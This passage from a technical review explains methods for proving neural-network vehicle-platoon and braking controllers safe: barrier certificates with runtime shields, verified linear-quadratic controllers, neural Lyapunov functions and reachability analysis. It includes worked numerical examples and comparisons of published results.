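3. Score both sets of runs. At each step, the score drops by the difference between the program's command and the one the network would have given in the same state. If the state is unsafe, it drops by a large fixed penalty instead.
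4. Move the coefficients towards the version with the better score, by an amount proportional to the difference in scores.
5. Repeat until the coefficients settle.

The program controls the cars in these simulations, and the network only supplies commands for comparison. The search therefore compares the program's commands with the network's in the states the program reaches, including any it reaches by mistake.

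A linear rule only has to keep the system safe, and the network can handle driving well. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that linear rules are usually good enough to ensure safety, even though they can't reproduce everything a large network does.

The researchers tried training the linear rule directly, without a network, on the pendulum with the control action limited to between −1 and 1. They failed to get a safe rule despite many attempts at tuning the training. When they used a trained network as the guide, they quickly found a linear rule that met the limit.

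### The barrier certificate

At this point the program has only done well in simulation. To prove it safe, Zhu and colleagues looked for a barrier certificate: a function *E* of the state that is positive in every unsafe state and never positive in a state the system can reach. It has to meet three conditions:

- *E*(*s*) > 0 for every unsafe state *s*
- *E*(*s*) ≤ 0 for every starting state *s*
- *E*(*s*′) − *E*(*s*) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from state *s* to state *s*′ in one time step

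The system starts with *E* at or below zero, and no step can raise it, so *E* never becomes positive and the system never reaches an unsafe state. The states where *E* ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, so the proof holds for any length of time.

The earlier example of a single follower that steers towards a 25-metre gap shows how the conditions work. With *d* and *c* again standing for the gap and the closing speed, and with the command updated every 0.01 seconds, this function is a barrier certificate:

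*E* = (*d* − 25)² − (*d* − 25) × *c* + 10 × *c*² − 100

From any allowed start, the first three terms add up to at most 75, so *E* is at most −25. If the gap is below the 5-metre threshold, the same terms exceed 390 at any closing speed, so *E* is above 290. Substituting the follower's rule into the equations of motion shows that *E* falls at every step unless the follower is exactly at its target, where *E* stays the same.

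Nobody could find such a function for a platoon by hand. Zhu and colleagues let *E* be any polynomial up to a chosen degree, normally 4, and had a solver compute the coefficients. It's hard in general to check that a polynomial is never negative, so they required the solver to write the relevant polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. This makes the search a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently. Because of this restriction, the search can fail even when the program is safe.

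The computation needed depends mainly on the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 495 of them with the eight variables of the four-car platoon, and up to 4,845 with the sixteen variables of the eight-car platoon. At degree 8, the eight-car platoon would need up to 735,471, and Zhu and colleagues' search at that degree found no certificate within their two-hour limit. For the pendulum, which has two variables and at most 45 coefficients at degree 8, the proof took 24 seconds.

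Even so, sixteen variables was a large system for this kind of proof. According to Zhu and colleagues, the method the 2014 truck study used to compute its safe set for two vehicles becomes impractical beyond about five variables.

### When one program is not enough

Sometimes no single linear rule is provably safe from every starting state. The method then splits the starting set:

1. Choose a starting state that no certificate covers yet, and draw a box around it.
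2. Fit a program for starts inside the box, and search for a certificate.
3. If the search fails, halve the size of the box and try again.
4. If it succeeds, keep the program and its certificate. Go back to the beginning if any starting states remain uncovered.

A separate solver checks whether the certificates cover the whole starting set. The resulting controller goes through the certificates in order and applies the linear rule paired with the first one that contains the current state. Each rule keeps the system inside its own certificate, so the combined controller is safe.

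Zhu and colleagues illustrated this with an oscillator that has two state variables, *x* and *y*. The first rule they found, 0.39*x* − 1.41*y*, had a certificate that did not cover the starting state *x* = 2.249, *y* = 2. The certificate for a second rule, 0.88*x* − 2.34*y*, covered all the starting states the first one missed, though it did not cover every starting state by itself either.

The procedure isn't guaranteed to finish, because the boxes can keep shrinking, but it finished on all fifteen problems. The four-car platoon needed four linear rules, while the eight-car platoon needed only one. The paper doesn't explain why the larger platoon needed fewer rules.

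### Running the network under the shield

The proof covers only the program, so at each time step the shield predicts the state the network's command would lead to. If that state lies outside every certificate, the shield uses the program's command instead.

An intervention shows that the network's command would have taken the platoon out of the certified set, but not necessarily that it would have caused a violation. In the example above, *E* reaches zero at a gap of 15 metres when the closing speed is zero, so a shield based on *E* would intervene there, although the limit is 5 metres. If 390 replaces 100 in the formula, all three conditions still hold, but the shield doesn't intervene until the gap shrinks to 5.25 metres. The number of interventions therefore depends on which certificate the solver finds as well as on the network.

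Zhu and colleagues allowed for bounded disturbances in the third condition, so a certificate can cover all of them. But the shield algorithm in the paper predicts only one next state, so a command could pass the check and a disturbance could still push the system out of the certified set. To prevent this, the shield would have to check every next state that the disturbance allows.

### Results for the two platoons

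Zhu and colleagues simulated each system 1,000 times, with 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds in each run.

| | Four cars | Eight cars |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 8 | 16 |
| Failures of the network alone | 8 | 40 |
| Linear rules in the program | 4 | 1 |
| Time to fit and prove the program | 609 s | 1,217 s |
| Shield interventions | 8 | 1,080 |
| Extra computing time with the shield | 3.17% | 6.05% |
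| Steps to settle, network with shield | 7.6 | 38.5 |
| Steps to settle, program alone | 9.6 | 55.4 |

The program is safe by itself, but the reason for keeping the network is that, when shielded, it settles the platoons in fewer steps. As the last two rows show, the program took on average 26% more steps than the shielded network for the four-car platoon and 44% more for the eight-car platoon.

They also suggest that the starting states were mild. At 0.01 seconds per step, the four-car platoon settled in less than a tenth of a second and the eight-car platoon in about 0.4 seconds, too little time for any car to change its speed by much. At 10 m/s², the hardest braking that Schürmann and Althoff allowed, a car loses less than 1 m/s in 0.076 seconds.

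With four cars, the shield intervened about once for each failure it prevented. With eight cars, it intervened 27 times per failure prevented. Zhu and colleagues attribute the repeated interventions to the network rather than to an overcautious program. After the shield corrected one command, the network's next command was also unsafe, and it took a series of corrections to bring the platoon to states that the network could handle. They add that all the states in which the shield intervened were unsafe, presumably meaning that the network would have caused a violation from there. They don't describe how they checked this for the platoon. For a different benchmark, an oscillator with a filter, they judged that 74% of interventions prevented an unsafe decision.

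If this explanation is right, the network's commands were consistently wrong in a region of states, and the program had to drive the platoon out of it. The shield intervened 1,080 times in five million steps, or about 0.02% of the time, but most of the steps took place after the platoon had settled and needed little control. If every intervention came before then, the shield overrode about 2.8% of the network's commands in that earlier period.

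### Two different counts for the same platoon

The paper also contains a second, much higher count. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the certificate for three of the benchmarks. These are the results for the eight-car platoon:

| Degree of the certificate | Time for the proof | Interventions | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
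| 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| 8 | none found in two hours | – | – |

At degree 4, this experiment records 37,990 interventions, about 35 times the 1,080 in the main results, which use the same degree. The paper mentions no difference in set-up that would account for this. The other two benchmarks in the experiment also have far more interventions at degree 4 than in the main results, with 40,542 compared with 65 for the pendulum and 128,851 compared with 236 for a car-steering problem.

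A different network or a tighter safety limit might explain the gap. In a third experiment, Zhu and colleagues put larger networks into changed environments, and the counts varied just as widely, with 8 interventions for a cart balancing a longer pole and 108,320 for the steering problem with an added obstacle. The counts depend heavily on the set-up, but we can't tell from this which set-up produced the 37,990.

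The shield is safe however often it intervenes, so the proof isn't affected. The uncertainty is about how well the network drove. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of all steps, but it would mean the program did much more of the driving than the main results suggest.

The comparison between degrees is still useful if the set-up stayed the same within the experiment. A higher-degree certificate is more flexible and can enclose more safe states, so the shield intervenes less. Going from degree 2 to degree 4 cut interventions by 14% and tripled the proof time. A degree 2 certificate was enough for the platoon, but the pendulum and the steering problem had no adequate certificate of that degree within the time limit.

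### What the proof covers

Zhu and colleagues proved that, in their model of the platoon, the program never breaks the distance limit from any state in the starting set, however long it runs. The same holds for the network with the shield, apart from the problem with disturbances. They proved nothing about the network alone, which failed in their own tests. The shielded runs had no failures, but they used the same model as the proof, so they could check the software but couldn't reveal a mistake in the model.

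The model uses Euler's method with steps of 0.01 seconds, treating each car's speed as constant within a step. Zhu and colleagues warn that this method can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. In a platoon where each car's acceleration is constant within a step, the true gap for the same commands is smaller than the model's gap by 0.005 seconds times the increase in closing speed since the start. An increase of 1 m/s gives an error of 5 millimetres.

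Limits on braking matter more, because none of the three conditions restricts the size of the commands, and a linear rule's command grows in proportion to the deviation from the target. If the rule calls for braking at 15 m/s² somewhere in the certified set, real brakes won't deliver it and the proof no longer applies. Schürmann and Althoff's method includes a limit of 10 m/s², which is still optimistic for ordinary tyres. Zhu and colleagues don't report a limit for the platoon.

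There is also a small doubt about the certificates, because the solver that computes them works with rounded numbers and a condition might fail by a tiny amount. The main text of the paper doesn't describe an exact check of the finished polynomials. A certificate that meets its conditions by a margin larger than the rounding errors would still be valid.

With this method, an operator can change the safety limit without retraining the network. Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limits to 30 degrees, and the old network failed in 41 of 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented all 41 failures with 414 interventions in five million steps. An operator could in principle do the same when a platoon needs a longer minimum gap in the rain, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

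### Linear controllers switched over time

Two members of the team, Xiong and Jagannathan, returned to the problem in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They generated the safe program before any training, instead of copying it from a network as the team had before, and kept the shield running while the network learned.

Their safe controllers come from the linear–quadratic regulator, a textbook method that computes the linear rule that minimizes a weighted total of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. They randomly varied the weights and the model of the system to produce a family of ten linear rules. A selector then picks one rule for each block of 100 steps. This program therefore switches rules according to the time, whereas the 2019 program switched according to the state.

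A platoon run of 1,000 steps has ten blocks, each with ten possible rules, which gives ten billion sequences. Xiong and Jagannathan cut the search down in several ways. For example, if one sequence's set of states lies entirely inside another's at the same step, they drop the sequence with the larger set, because the smaller set is at least as safe.

To check a sequence, they compute the reachable set at each step, with bounded random noise added every time. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the sequence is fully verified for 1,000 steps. If some do overlap, the method gives an upper bound on the probability of being in an unsafe state:

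probability of an unsafe state ≤ highest probability density × volume of the unsafe part

Suppose a follower's margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 metres at the start. The probability density is then 2.5 per metre. If the controller halves this range, the density doubles to 5 per metre. If 1 centimetre of the new range lies beyond the safety limit, the probability of being unsafe at that step is at most 5%.

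For the platoons, none of the sets overlapped the unsafe states, so the result for the safe controllers doesn't rely on probabilities. It covers only a limited time, since 1,000 steps would last 10 seconds with the 0.01-second steps used in the 2019 paper. Other benchmarks with increased noise needed the probability bound. With more noise on the pendulum, the average safety bound fell to 0.97, and the shielded network broke the limits 13 times during training, compared with 1,890 times for an unshielded one.

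### How the newer shield works

The 2021 shield handles noise more carefully than the 2019 one. It checks every next state that the noise allows, and it passes the network's command if each one is either in the starting set or close enough to where the safe controller would have taken the system. Xiong and Jagannathan verified the safe controllers against more noise than they expected in use, and a state is close enough if the network's command adds no more deviation than the difference.

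This can leave the network little freedom outside the starting set, though it has more inside. For the platoon, the verified noise was 0.002 per step. If a step lasts 0.01 seconds, the network's acceleration outside the set can differ from the safe controller's by at most about 0.2 m/s², and by less if there is any real noise.

The safety proof for the shield leaves a step unstated. After the network brings the platoon back into the starting set, the guarantee holds only if the sequence of linear rules restarts. The printed algorithm doesn't include this restart. Restarting would be valid for a platoon, whose equations don't change over time, but not for a system such as a drone in changing wind.

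### Platoon results from 2021

The platoon benchmark again has eight cars. It has fifteen state variables instead of sixteen, probably because the model omits the leader's position, which has no effect on the gaps. Xiong and Jagannathan also made larger versions by "stacking" several slightly different platoons into one system.

| Platoons of eight cars | State variables | Time to find verified controllers | Violations in training, no shield | Violations in training, shield | Reward relative to unshielded network |
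|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3.1 s | 69 | 0 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.4 s | 1,137 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 60 | 1.8 s | 1,863 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 120 | 5.1 s | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The new method finds a verified controller for eight cars in about three seconds, compared with 1,217 seconds in 2019. Much of the gain comes from solving an easier problem, because the new method handles only linear systems, covers a fixed number of steps, and doesn't have to imitate a network. Xiong and Jagannathan also ran the 2019 tool on 20 of their benchmarks, and it failed to find a verified controller within an hour on 13 of them.

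The stacked systems are less impressive than their size suggests, because the cars in one platoon don't affect those in another. Eight stacked platoons are therefore eight separate eight-car problems rather than one 64-car problem. The largest system Xiong and Jagannathan verified has 896 variables, but it consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model. They acknowledge that they could have verified each copy separately, and say they stacked them to show that the algorithm can handle high dimensions. The results do show that, but they don't show how it would perform on a single long platoon, where a disturbance can travel from car to car.

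Shielding during training prevented every violation, which would matter most if the training used real vehicles. With one platoon, the shielded network earned 1.83 times the reward of the unshielded one, but with two and four platoons it earned less. The shield may have hindered the network in those cases, or the unshielded network may have earned some of its extra reward by breaking the limits.

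### The dispute over copying from a network

Xiong and Jagannathan argue that copying a safe program from a network works only if the network was trained mainly for safety. In a test on the pendulum, they trained a network with a reward for safety alone and fitted 50 linear controllers to it, and the 2019 tool verified 35. When they added a reward for keeping the pendulum moving, the tool verified none.

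The same conflict could easily arise in a platoon. A reward for saving fuel favours small gaps, so the trained network would drive close to the safety limit, and so would a program fitted to it. However, the test used only a pendulum, and Xiong and Jagannathan seem to have checked each linear controller separately. The full 2019 method might have succeeded with some of these controllers by splitting the starting set and combining several rules. It also penalises unsafe states during the fitting, which pulls the program away from an unsafe network but makes it a poorer match.

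In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson, Verma and colleagues argued that a shield computed before training does not reflect what the network has learned and can restrict it needlessly. Their system, REVEL, starts with a hand-made safe controller as the shield. It trains a network under that shield, fits a new, provably safe controller to the trained network, and repeats the cycle with the new controller as the shield.

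On 10 benchmarks, none of them a platoon, REVEL outperformed a fixed shield on four, two of them by a large margin. It needed more computing time, because on most of the benchmarks it spent an average of 87% of the total constructing new shields. REVEL still copies its safe controllers from a network, so Xiong and Jagannathan criticize it too. Their own shield is fixed before training, which leaves it open to the objection that Anderson and colleagues had raised. The lower rewards on the stacked platoons fit that objection but don't prove it, since Xiong and Jagannathan didn't compare their shield with one that adapts.

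Another way to avoid the conflict is to do without the network. In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, Wang and Zhu train the program directly, so no separate fitting step is needed. In each round of training, a verifier estimates the program's worst-case violation of the safety limits, and the program is adjusted to reduce it.

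## A platoon controller trained together with its stability proof

The 2019 and 2021 proofs depend on a shield. In *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaham and Padır (2024) tried to prove that the controller network itself stabilizes the platoon. They trained the controller together with a second network, a neural Lyapunov function, which measures how far the platoon is from its target state. If this measure falls at every time step, the platoon settles at its target gaps and speeds.

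The researchers obtained verified controllers for platoons of two vehicles and, in a single training run, for three. The check took too much computation for larger platoons, so they skipped it for the four model cars they drove and the 100 vehicles they simulated. Those two controllers therefore have no proof, though neither caused a collision in the tests.

### The error state

Each vehicle's controller receives two numbers:

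- gap error = gap − desired gap
- speed error = speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed

Both are negative when a follower is too close and still closing in. The desired gap is a constant distance, and the platoon is at its target when every error is zero.

The vehicles differ in how quickly they respond to commands, but a change of variables lets one network control them all. A vehicle that approaches its commanded speed with a lag of τ seconds has an acceleration of (commanded speed − own speed) / τ. If its computer multiplies the acceleration that the network outputs by τ and adds the vehicle's own speed, the resulting speed command produces exactly that acceleration. The computer needs τ only for this conversion, so τ does not have to be an input to the network.

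### Two conditions and two losses

A Lyapunov function *V* turns all the errors in the platoon into a single number. It has to meet two conditions, where *x* is the current state and *x*′ the state one time step later:

- Positivity: *V*(*x*) is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- Decrease: *V*(*x*′) < *V*(*x*) everywhere except at the target.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter decrease condition that requires *V* to fall by at least a fixed percentage per step. This also gives a decay rate for the errors.

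Training needs a loss for each condition, which is a number that shows how badly a state violates it. Without safety margins, the two losses are:

- positivity loss = the larger of 0 and −*V*(*x*)
- decrease loss = the larger of 0 and *V*(*x*′) − *V*(*x*)

If *V* rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in one step, the decrease loss is 0.03. The training algorithm can reduce this loss by changing *V*, or by changing the controller so that the platoon moves to a state where *V* is lower. Margins are necessary in practice because a *V* that is zero everywhere would otherwise make both losses zero.

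Shaham and Padır also added a penalty for being too close to the vehicle ahead, which encouraged the controller to act aggressively when a crash was near. They added no matching penalty for falling too far behind. In the 100-vehicle simulation, the penalty applied to any vehicle within 2 metres of the one ahead.

### Searching for the worst violation

Low losses at the sampled states don't prove that the conditions hold at other states. Shaham and Padır built on a method from Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, who had applied it to an inverted pendulum and to quadrotor drones. In outline, it works like this:

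1. Train both networks on a set of sample states.
2. Search a bounded region of states for the one that violates each condition most.
3. If a violation exists, use that state as a counterexample for further training, and search again.
4. Stop when the search shows that no state in the region violates either condition.

The search can be exhaustive because the networks are built from simple pieces. Shaham and Padır used neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and multiply a negative one by 0.1. For an input *z* between −10 and 10, four inequalities and a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1 reproduce such a neuron exactly, with output *y*:

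- *y* ≥ *z* and *y* ≥ 0.1*z*
- *y* ≤ 0.1*z* + 9*b*
- *y* ≤ *z* + 9(1 − *b*)

The output must equal *z* if *b* is 1 and 0.1*z* if *b* is 0. With linear equations for the vehicles, the whole search becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The solver divides the problem into cases and calculates an upper limit on the violation in each. It drops a case when this limit is no higher than a violation it has already found, and divides the others further. Once no cases remain, it has found the worst violation in the region.

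If the worst violation is zero, the condition holds at every state in the region, including states that training never sampled. A search that runs out of time without finding a violation does not prove that the condition holds, and neither does a quick search by gradient ascent on the loss. Li and colleagues run a gradient search first in their verifier, but only to find counterexamples before they attempt a proof.

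### From stability to a minimum gap

Like string stability, this kind of stability doesn't guarantee a safe gap, as Zakerimanesh, Qiu and Tavakoli point out in *Stability and Intervehicle Distance Analysis of Heterogeneous Platoons in Look-Ahead Topologies*. *V* combines gap and speed errors, so it can fall while a gap is still shrinking.

A Lyapunov function can nevertheless provide a distance guarantee. Take all the states in the verified region where *V* is below some level ρ, and check that no step from these states leaves the region. Since *V* falls, the platoon can never leave this set. If no gap error in the set is larger than *e*, then:

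smallest possible gap ≥ desired gap − *e*

For example, let a follower drive behind a car at constant speed, with a desired gap of 5 metres and time steps of 0.1 seconds. Call the gap error *p* and the speed error *q*, and replace the two networks with simple formulas:

- acceleration = *p* + 2*q*
- *V* = *p*² + *pq* + *q*²

Substituting the first formula into the equations of motion shows that *V* falls by 0.09*p*² + 0.17*pq* + 0.27*q*² per step. This decrease is positive unless both errors are zero, and it is always at least 7.9% of *V*.

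Suppose the verified region is a box with gap errors of up to 1 metre and speed errors of up to 1 m/s, in either direction. The set where *V* is at most 0.75 just fits inside the box. The largest gap error in this set is 1 metre, so a follower that starts in the set always keeps a gap of at least 4 metres.

A follower that starts 4.5 metres behind the car and closes at 0.5 m/s is on the edge of the set, with *V* equal to 0.75. Its gap shrinks to 4.38 metres before it recovers, so the bound of 4 metres is correct and slightly conservative. The 7.9% rate also guarantees that the gap error is at most 13 centimetres after five seconds.

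The whole box can't replace the smaller set, because the follower can leave the box even while *V* falls. In one corner of the box, the gap is 4 metres and the follower is closing at 1 m/s. One step later, *V* has fallen from 3 to 2.47, but the gap has shrunk to 3.9 metres and the follower is outside the box.

The guarantee also assumes the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If that car suddenly slows by 0.5 m/s while the follower is at the 4.5-metre start, *V* jumps from 0.75 to 1.75. *V* decreases everywhere with these formulas, so a weaker bound of 3.47 metres still holds. A neural controller verified only within the box would no longer have any guarantee.

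In their conclusions, Shaham and Padır claim stability for small platoons but don't derive a minimum gap from it. They leave explicit safety certificates, in the form of barrier functions, to future work. To get a distance bound from one of their verified controllers, someone would still have to choose a level ρ, check that the platoon cannot leave the resulting set, and compute the largest gap error in that set.

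### Why verification stopped at three vehicles

| Vehicles | Training episodes | Verification | Collisions between vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | often about 50, up to 200 | succeeded | – |
| 3 | up to 500 | succeeded once | – |
| 4 (model cars) | about 100 | skipped | 0 in 10 runs |
| 100 (simulated) | about 100 | skipped | 0 in 10 runs |

Shaham and Padır say they skipped verification because the space of states to search becomes very large and the number of 0-or-1 variables grows in proportion to the length of the platoon. Each of these variables can double the number of cases. The networks for the 100-vehicle simulation had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so 100 copies of the controller would need up to 6,400 such variables, plus those for the Lyapunov function.

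Training was also unreliable. The number of episodes varied widely even with two vehicles, and seemed to depend mostly on the networks' random starting values or the random training data. Shaham and Padır tried starting from a Lyapunov function they had already verified for a smaller platoon, but this didn't help.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) also note, in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, that most methods for proving the stability of neural controllers rely on computationally demanding solvers, including mixed-integer ones. Li and colleagues say such methods scale poorly because they make limited use of graphics processors and parallel computing. Their verifier instead computes approximate limits for tens of thousands of small regions at once.

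### The test with four model cars

Shaham and Padır ran the hardware test on four one-tenth-scale F1Tenth cars. Shaham, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) had already set up these cars with onboard sensors and tested conventional controllers on them in *Design and Realization of a Benchmarking Testbed for Evaluating Autonomous Platooning Algorithms*.

Shaham and Padır tested the neural controller, which they had trained in simulation, in ten runs. In each run, the lead car drove aggressively around a course for 30 seconds, reaching almost 4 m/s on the straights and slowing to about 1.5 m/s in the curves, and then stopped suddenly. They compared the neural controller with a linear feedback rule and with distributed model predictive control, in which each car repeatedly plans its motion a short way ahead and shares the plan with other cars.

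With the neural controller, no car hit another car or the edge of the course. With the other two controllers, cars sometimes hit the edge, and with linear feedback they also sometimes hit each other during the final stop. No controller was clearly best on average tracking error.

The sudden stop makes this a harder test than many simulations, but ten runs are few. A controller that caused a collision in a quarter of such runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without one. Shaham and Padır suspect that the cars that hit the edge had copied the speed of the car ahead too closely in the curves and slipped sideways. The certificate wouldn't cover that risk, because the error state describes only gaps and speeds.

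### One hundred simulated vehicles

In the simulation, the first vehicle accelerated from 20 to 25 m/s and then slowed back to 20 m/s. The desired gap was 5 metres. Shaham and Padır gave the vehicles randomly chosen response parameters between 0.2 and 0.8 and added random noise to the motion and the measurements.

Neither the neural controller nor model predictive control caused a collision in ten runs, while linear feedback caused many towards the back of the platoon. The neural controller did worse than linear feedback in short platoons and better in long ones. Disturbances still grew along the platoon under the neural controller, with vehicles further back speeding up and slowing down more than those near the front.

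At 20 m/s, a 5-metre gap is a time headway of 0.25 seconds. Shaham and Padır call this gap aggressive, since common practice would suggest 40 metres. By the braking formula, this gap is enough for an emergency stop only if the follower brakes at least as hard as the leader and responds within 0.25 seconds. The simulations didn't test such a stop, because the leader never made one.

Shaham and Padır also plotted the controller's output for different errors. The controller quickly reaches its maximum deceleration of 3 m/s² when a vehicle is too close and closing in, and reacts less sharply when a vehicle is far behind and catching up. Within its limits, the output looks roughly like a few linear rules joined together. Shaham and Padır suggest designing controllers of that shape directly and proving them stable by conventional analysis, without a learned certificate.

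### Two versions of the abstract

An early abstract of the paper states that the algorithm relies on advances in learning "stability and safety certificates". A later abstract mentions only stability certificates, but the title still calls the controller "safe".

The early wording refers to the research that the algorithm draws on and is not a claim that the platoon has a safety certificate. The later wording matches the method, which trains a Lyapunov function but no barrier function. For the four-car and 100-vehicle platoons, the evidence for "safe" is the penalty for small gaps during training and the test runs without collisions. Platoons of two and three vehicles also have a stability proof, from which one could derive a minimum gap.

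### One certificate per vehicle

Giving each vehicle its own small Lyapunov function avoids having to search for one function that covers the whole platoon. In *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023) trained such functions together with controllers for five trucks, then reused the controllers for 100 trucks without further training. But they checked the Lyapunov conditions only at sampled states, and they describe their functions as candidates.

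*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added the missing verification. Its condition limits each vehicle's next value of *V* to a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' current values, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. The weights add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9 and no vehicle's current value is above 1, the next values can't exceed 0.9 plus the allowance, however long the platoon is.

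Vehicles with the same equations and the same kind of neighbours can share a certificate, so the verifier needs to check only one vehicle of each type. For a simulated platoon of 50 automated and human-driven vehicles, training and verification took about 1,100 seconds, including 47 seconds for verification. Training and verifying every vehicle separately didn't finish within four hours.

Zhou and colleagues used these certificates to prove string stability. In one test, speed swings of 7 m/s grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next under the original neural controller, but shrank slightly under the verified one. A guaranteed minimum gap could follow as before, and it could allow for changes in the leader's speed if the proof includes them as disturbances. The guarantee would hold only while every vehicle stays within the range of states the verifier checked.

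## Two-vehicle controllers checked by reachability analysis

Reachability analysis can check a controller after training, without a certificate or a shield. A tool encloses the reachable set step by step up to a fixed horizon and checks that this enclosure never overlaps the unsafe set.

Two car-following problems show how limited such a result can be. In the first, a network trained by reinforcement learning brakes for a stationary vehicle, but the proof covers only four seconds of a stop that takes more than eight. The second is a standard benchmark for cruise control. Every tool in the 2025 and 2026 competitions verified it in less than half a minute, but a follower that ignored the leader and held its speed would also pass.

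### Pushing a set of states through the loop

The earlier follower, which steers towards a gap of 25 metres behind a car at constant speed, shows the steps. To keep the arithmetic short, let its policy choose a new acceleration once a second, and let the gap change at the old closing speed in between. The starting set contains gaps from 20 to 30 metres and closing speeds from −2 to 2 m/s. Two multipliers *m* and *n*, each between −1 and 1, describe all of it:

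- gap = 25 + 5*m*
- closing speed = 2*n*

Substituting these into the policy, 0.1 × (gap − 25) − 0.7 × closing speed, gives an acceleration of 0.5*m* − 1.4*n*. One second later, the set is:

- gap = 25 + 5*m* − 2*n*
- closing speed = 2*n* + 0.5*m* − 1.4*n* = 0.5*m* + 0.6*n*

With the multipliers at their limits, the smallest gap is 18 metres and the highest closing speed is 1.1 m/s.

*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used star sets. A star set contains the points formed by adding multiples of fixed vectors to a centre, with linear limits on the multipliers.

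Each layer of a neural network first computes weighted sums, which change only the set's centre and vectors. Each neuron then passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. If a neuron's input is the closing speed, 2*n*, the tool cuts the set at *n* = 0 and follows the two halves separately, with an output of 2*n* where *n* is positive and zero where it is negative. A neuron whose input has the same sign throughout the set needs no cut, so Tran and colleagues first compute the range of each input. Twenty neurons that need a cut can produce up to about a million pieces.

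### Why the computed set grows too large

A simpler method stores only the range of each variable. In the example, it records closing speeds between −2 and 2 m/s and accelerations between −1.9 and 1.9 m/s², but not that the follower brakes in the states where it is closing fast. It therefore has to allow for a follower that closes at 2 m/s and accelerates at 1.9 m/s², which gives a closing speed of 3.9 m/s after one second. The next step starts from this inflated range, so the error compounds:

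| Time | Smallest gap, exact | Smallest gap, ranges only | Highest closing speed, exact | Highest closing speed, ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m | 20.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 18.0 m | 18.0 m | 1.1 m/s | 3.9 m/s |
| 2 s | 17.9 m | 14.1 m | 0.7 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| 3 s | 18.6 m | 6.8 m | 0.9 m/s | 13.6 m/s |
| 4 s | 19.5 m | −6.8 m | 0.9 m/s | 24.9 m/s |

The method is sound, but by the fourth second its ranges include a collision, so it cannot prove that the controller is safe, even though the follower never comes closer than 17.9 metres.

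Star sets avoid this error because the state and the command share the same multipliers. Their drawback is the growing number of pieces. Tran and colleagues needed 831 seconds to compute 50 steps of their braking problem exactly. They cut this to 104 seconds by enclosing all the pieces in a single box after each step. The box includes some states that the car can't reach, but the method still tracks which state leads to which command within each step. The added error was almost zero for the first 45 steps and small in the last five.

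Errors can build up more when there are more control steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the ARCH competition, in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. Most tools could not handle one problem, a cart balancing a pole, which involves 500 control steps in ten seconds. On another, a spacecraft docking under a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the simulations looked stable but the set computed by the tool CORA "explodes over time".

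Tools can reduce the error by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes and analysing each one separately. The tool CROWN-Reach verified a quadrotor drone this way with 1,024 boxes in just under an hour. The number of boxes, and with it the computing time, rises quickly with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of the sixteen variables in the eight-car platoon of 2019 would already give 65,536 boxes.

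The training method also affects how hard a network is to verify. For a robot that must drive around an obstacle, researchers trained one network by ordinary reinforcement learning and another on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach, another tool, could verify only the second.

### An emergency-braking network

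Tran and colleagues trained their braking controller, a neural network, in the driving simulator CARLA. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h, and the network takes over when the car is about 100 metres away. The network has two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 neurons, and computes a brake command from the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle.

The reward consists of two penalties. The penalty for a collision is proportional to the force of the impact, and the penalty for stopping more than 5 metres from the obstacle is 20 points plus 1.6 points for each metre beyond 5. After 1,000 training runs, the network performed well. In one run, it took control of the car at 25.6 m/s, 97.3 metres from the obstacle, and stopped it 1.88 metres short of the obstacle after 8.53 seconds.

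For the proof, Tran and colleagues replaced the simulator with two equations and checked that the results matched. In each step of 1/15 of a second, the distance falls by speed × 1/15 and the speed changes by acceleration × 1/15. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the brake command and the speed into an acceleration.

The older methods failed on this second network because they computed the possible brake commands and the possible speeds separately, then allowed every combination, including light braking at speeds where the controller brakes hard. Their sets became too large to use after two steps.

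### The time-to-collision condition

The proof doesn't use a minimum-distance constraint. Instead, Tran and colleagues compare two times:

- time to collision: how long the car would take to reach the obstacle if it kept its present acceleration
- full-braking time: how long the car would take to stop with the brakes fully applied, which is roughly its speed divided by 12.5

The car is safe as long as the time to collision is longer. If it is braking hard enough to stop before the obstacle, it never collides, so the condition holds.

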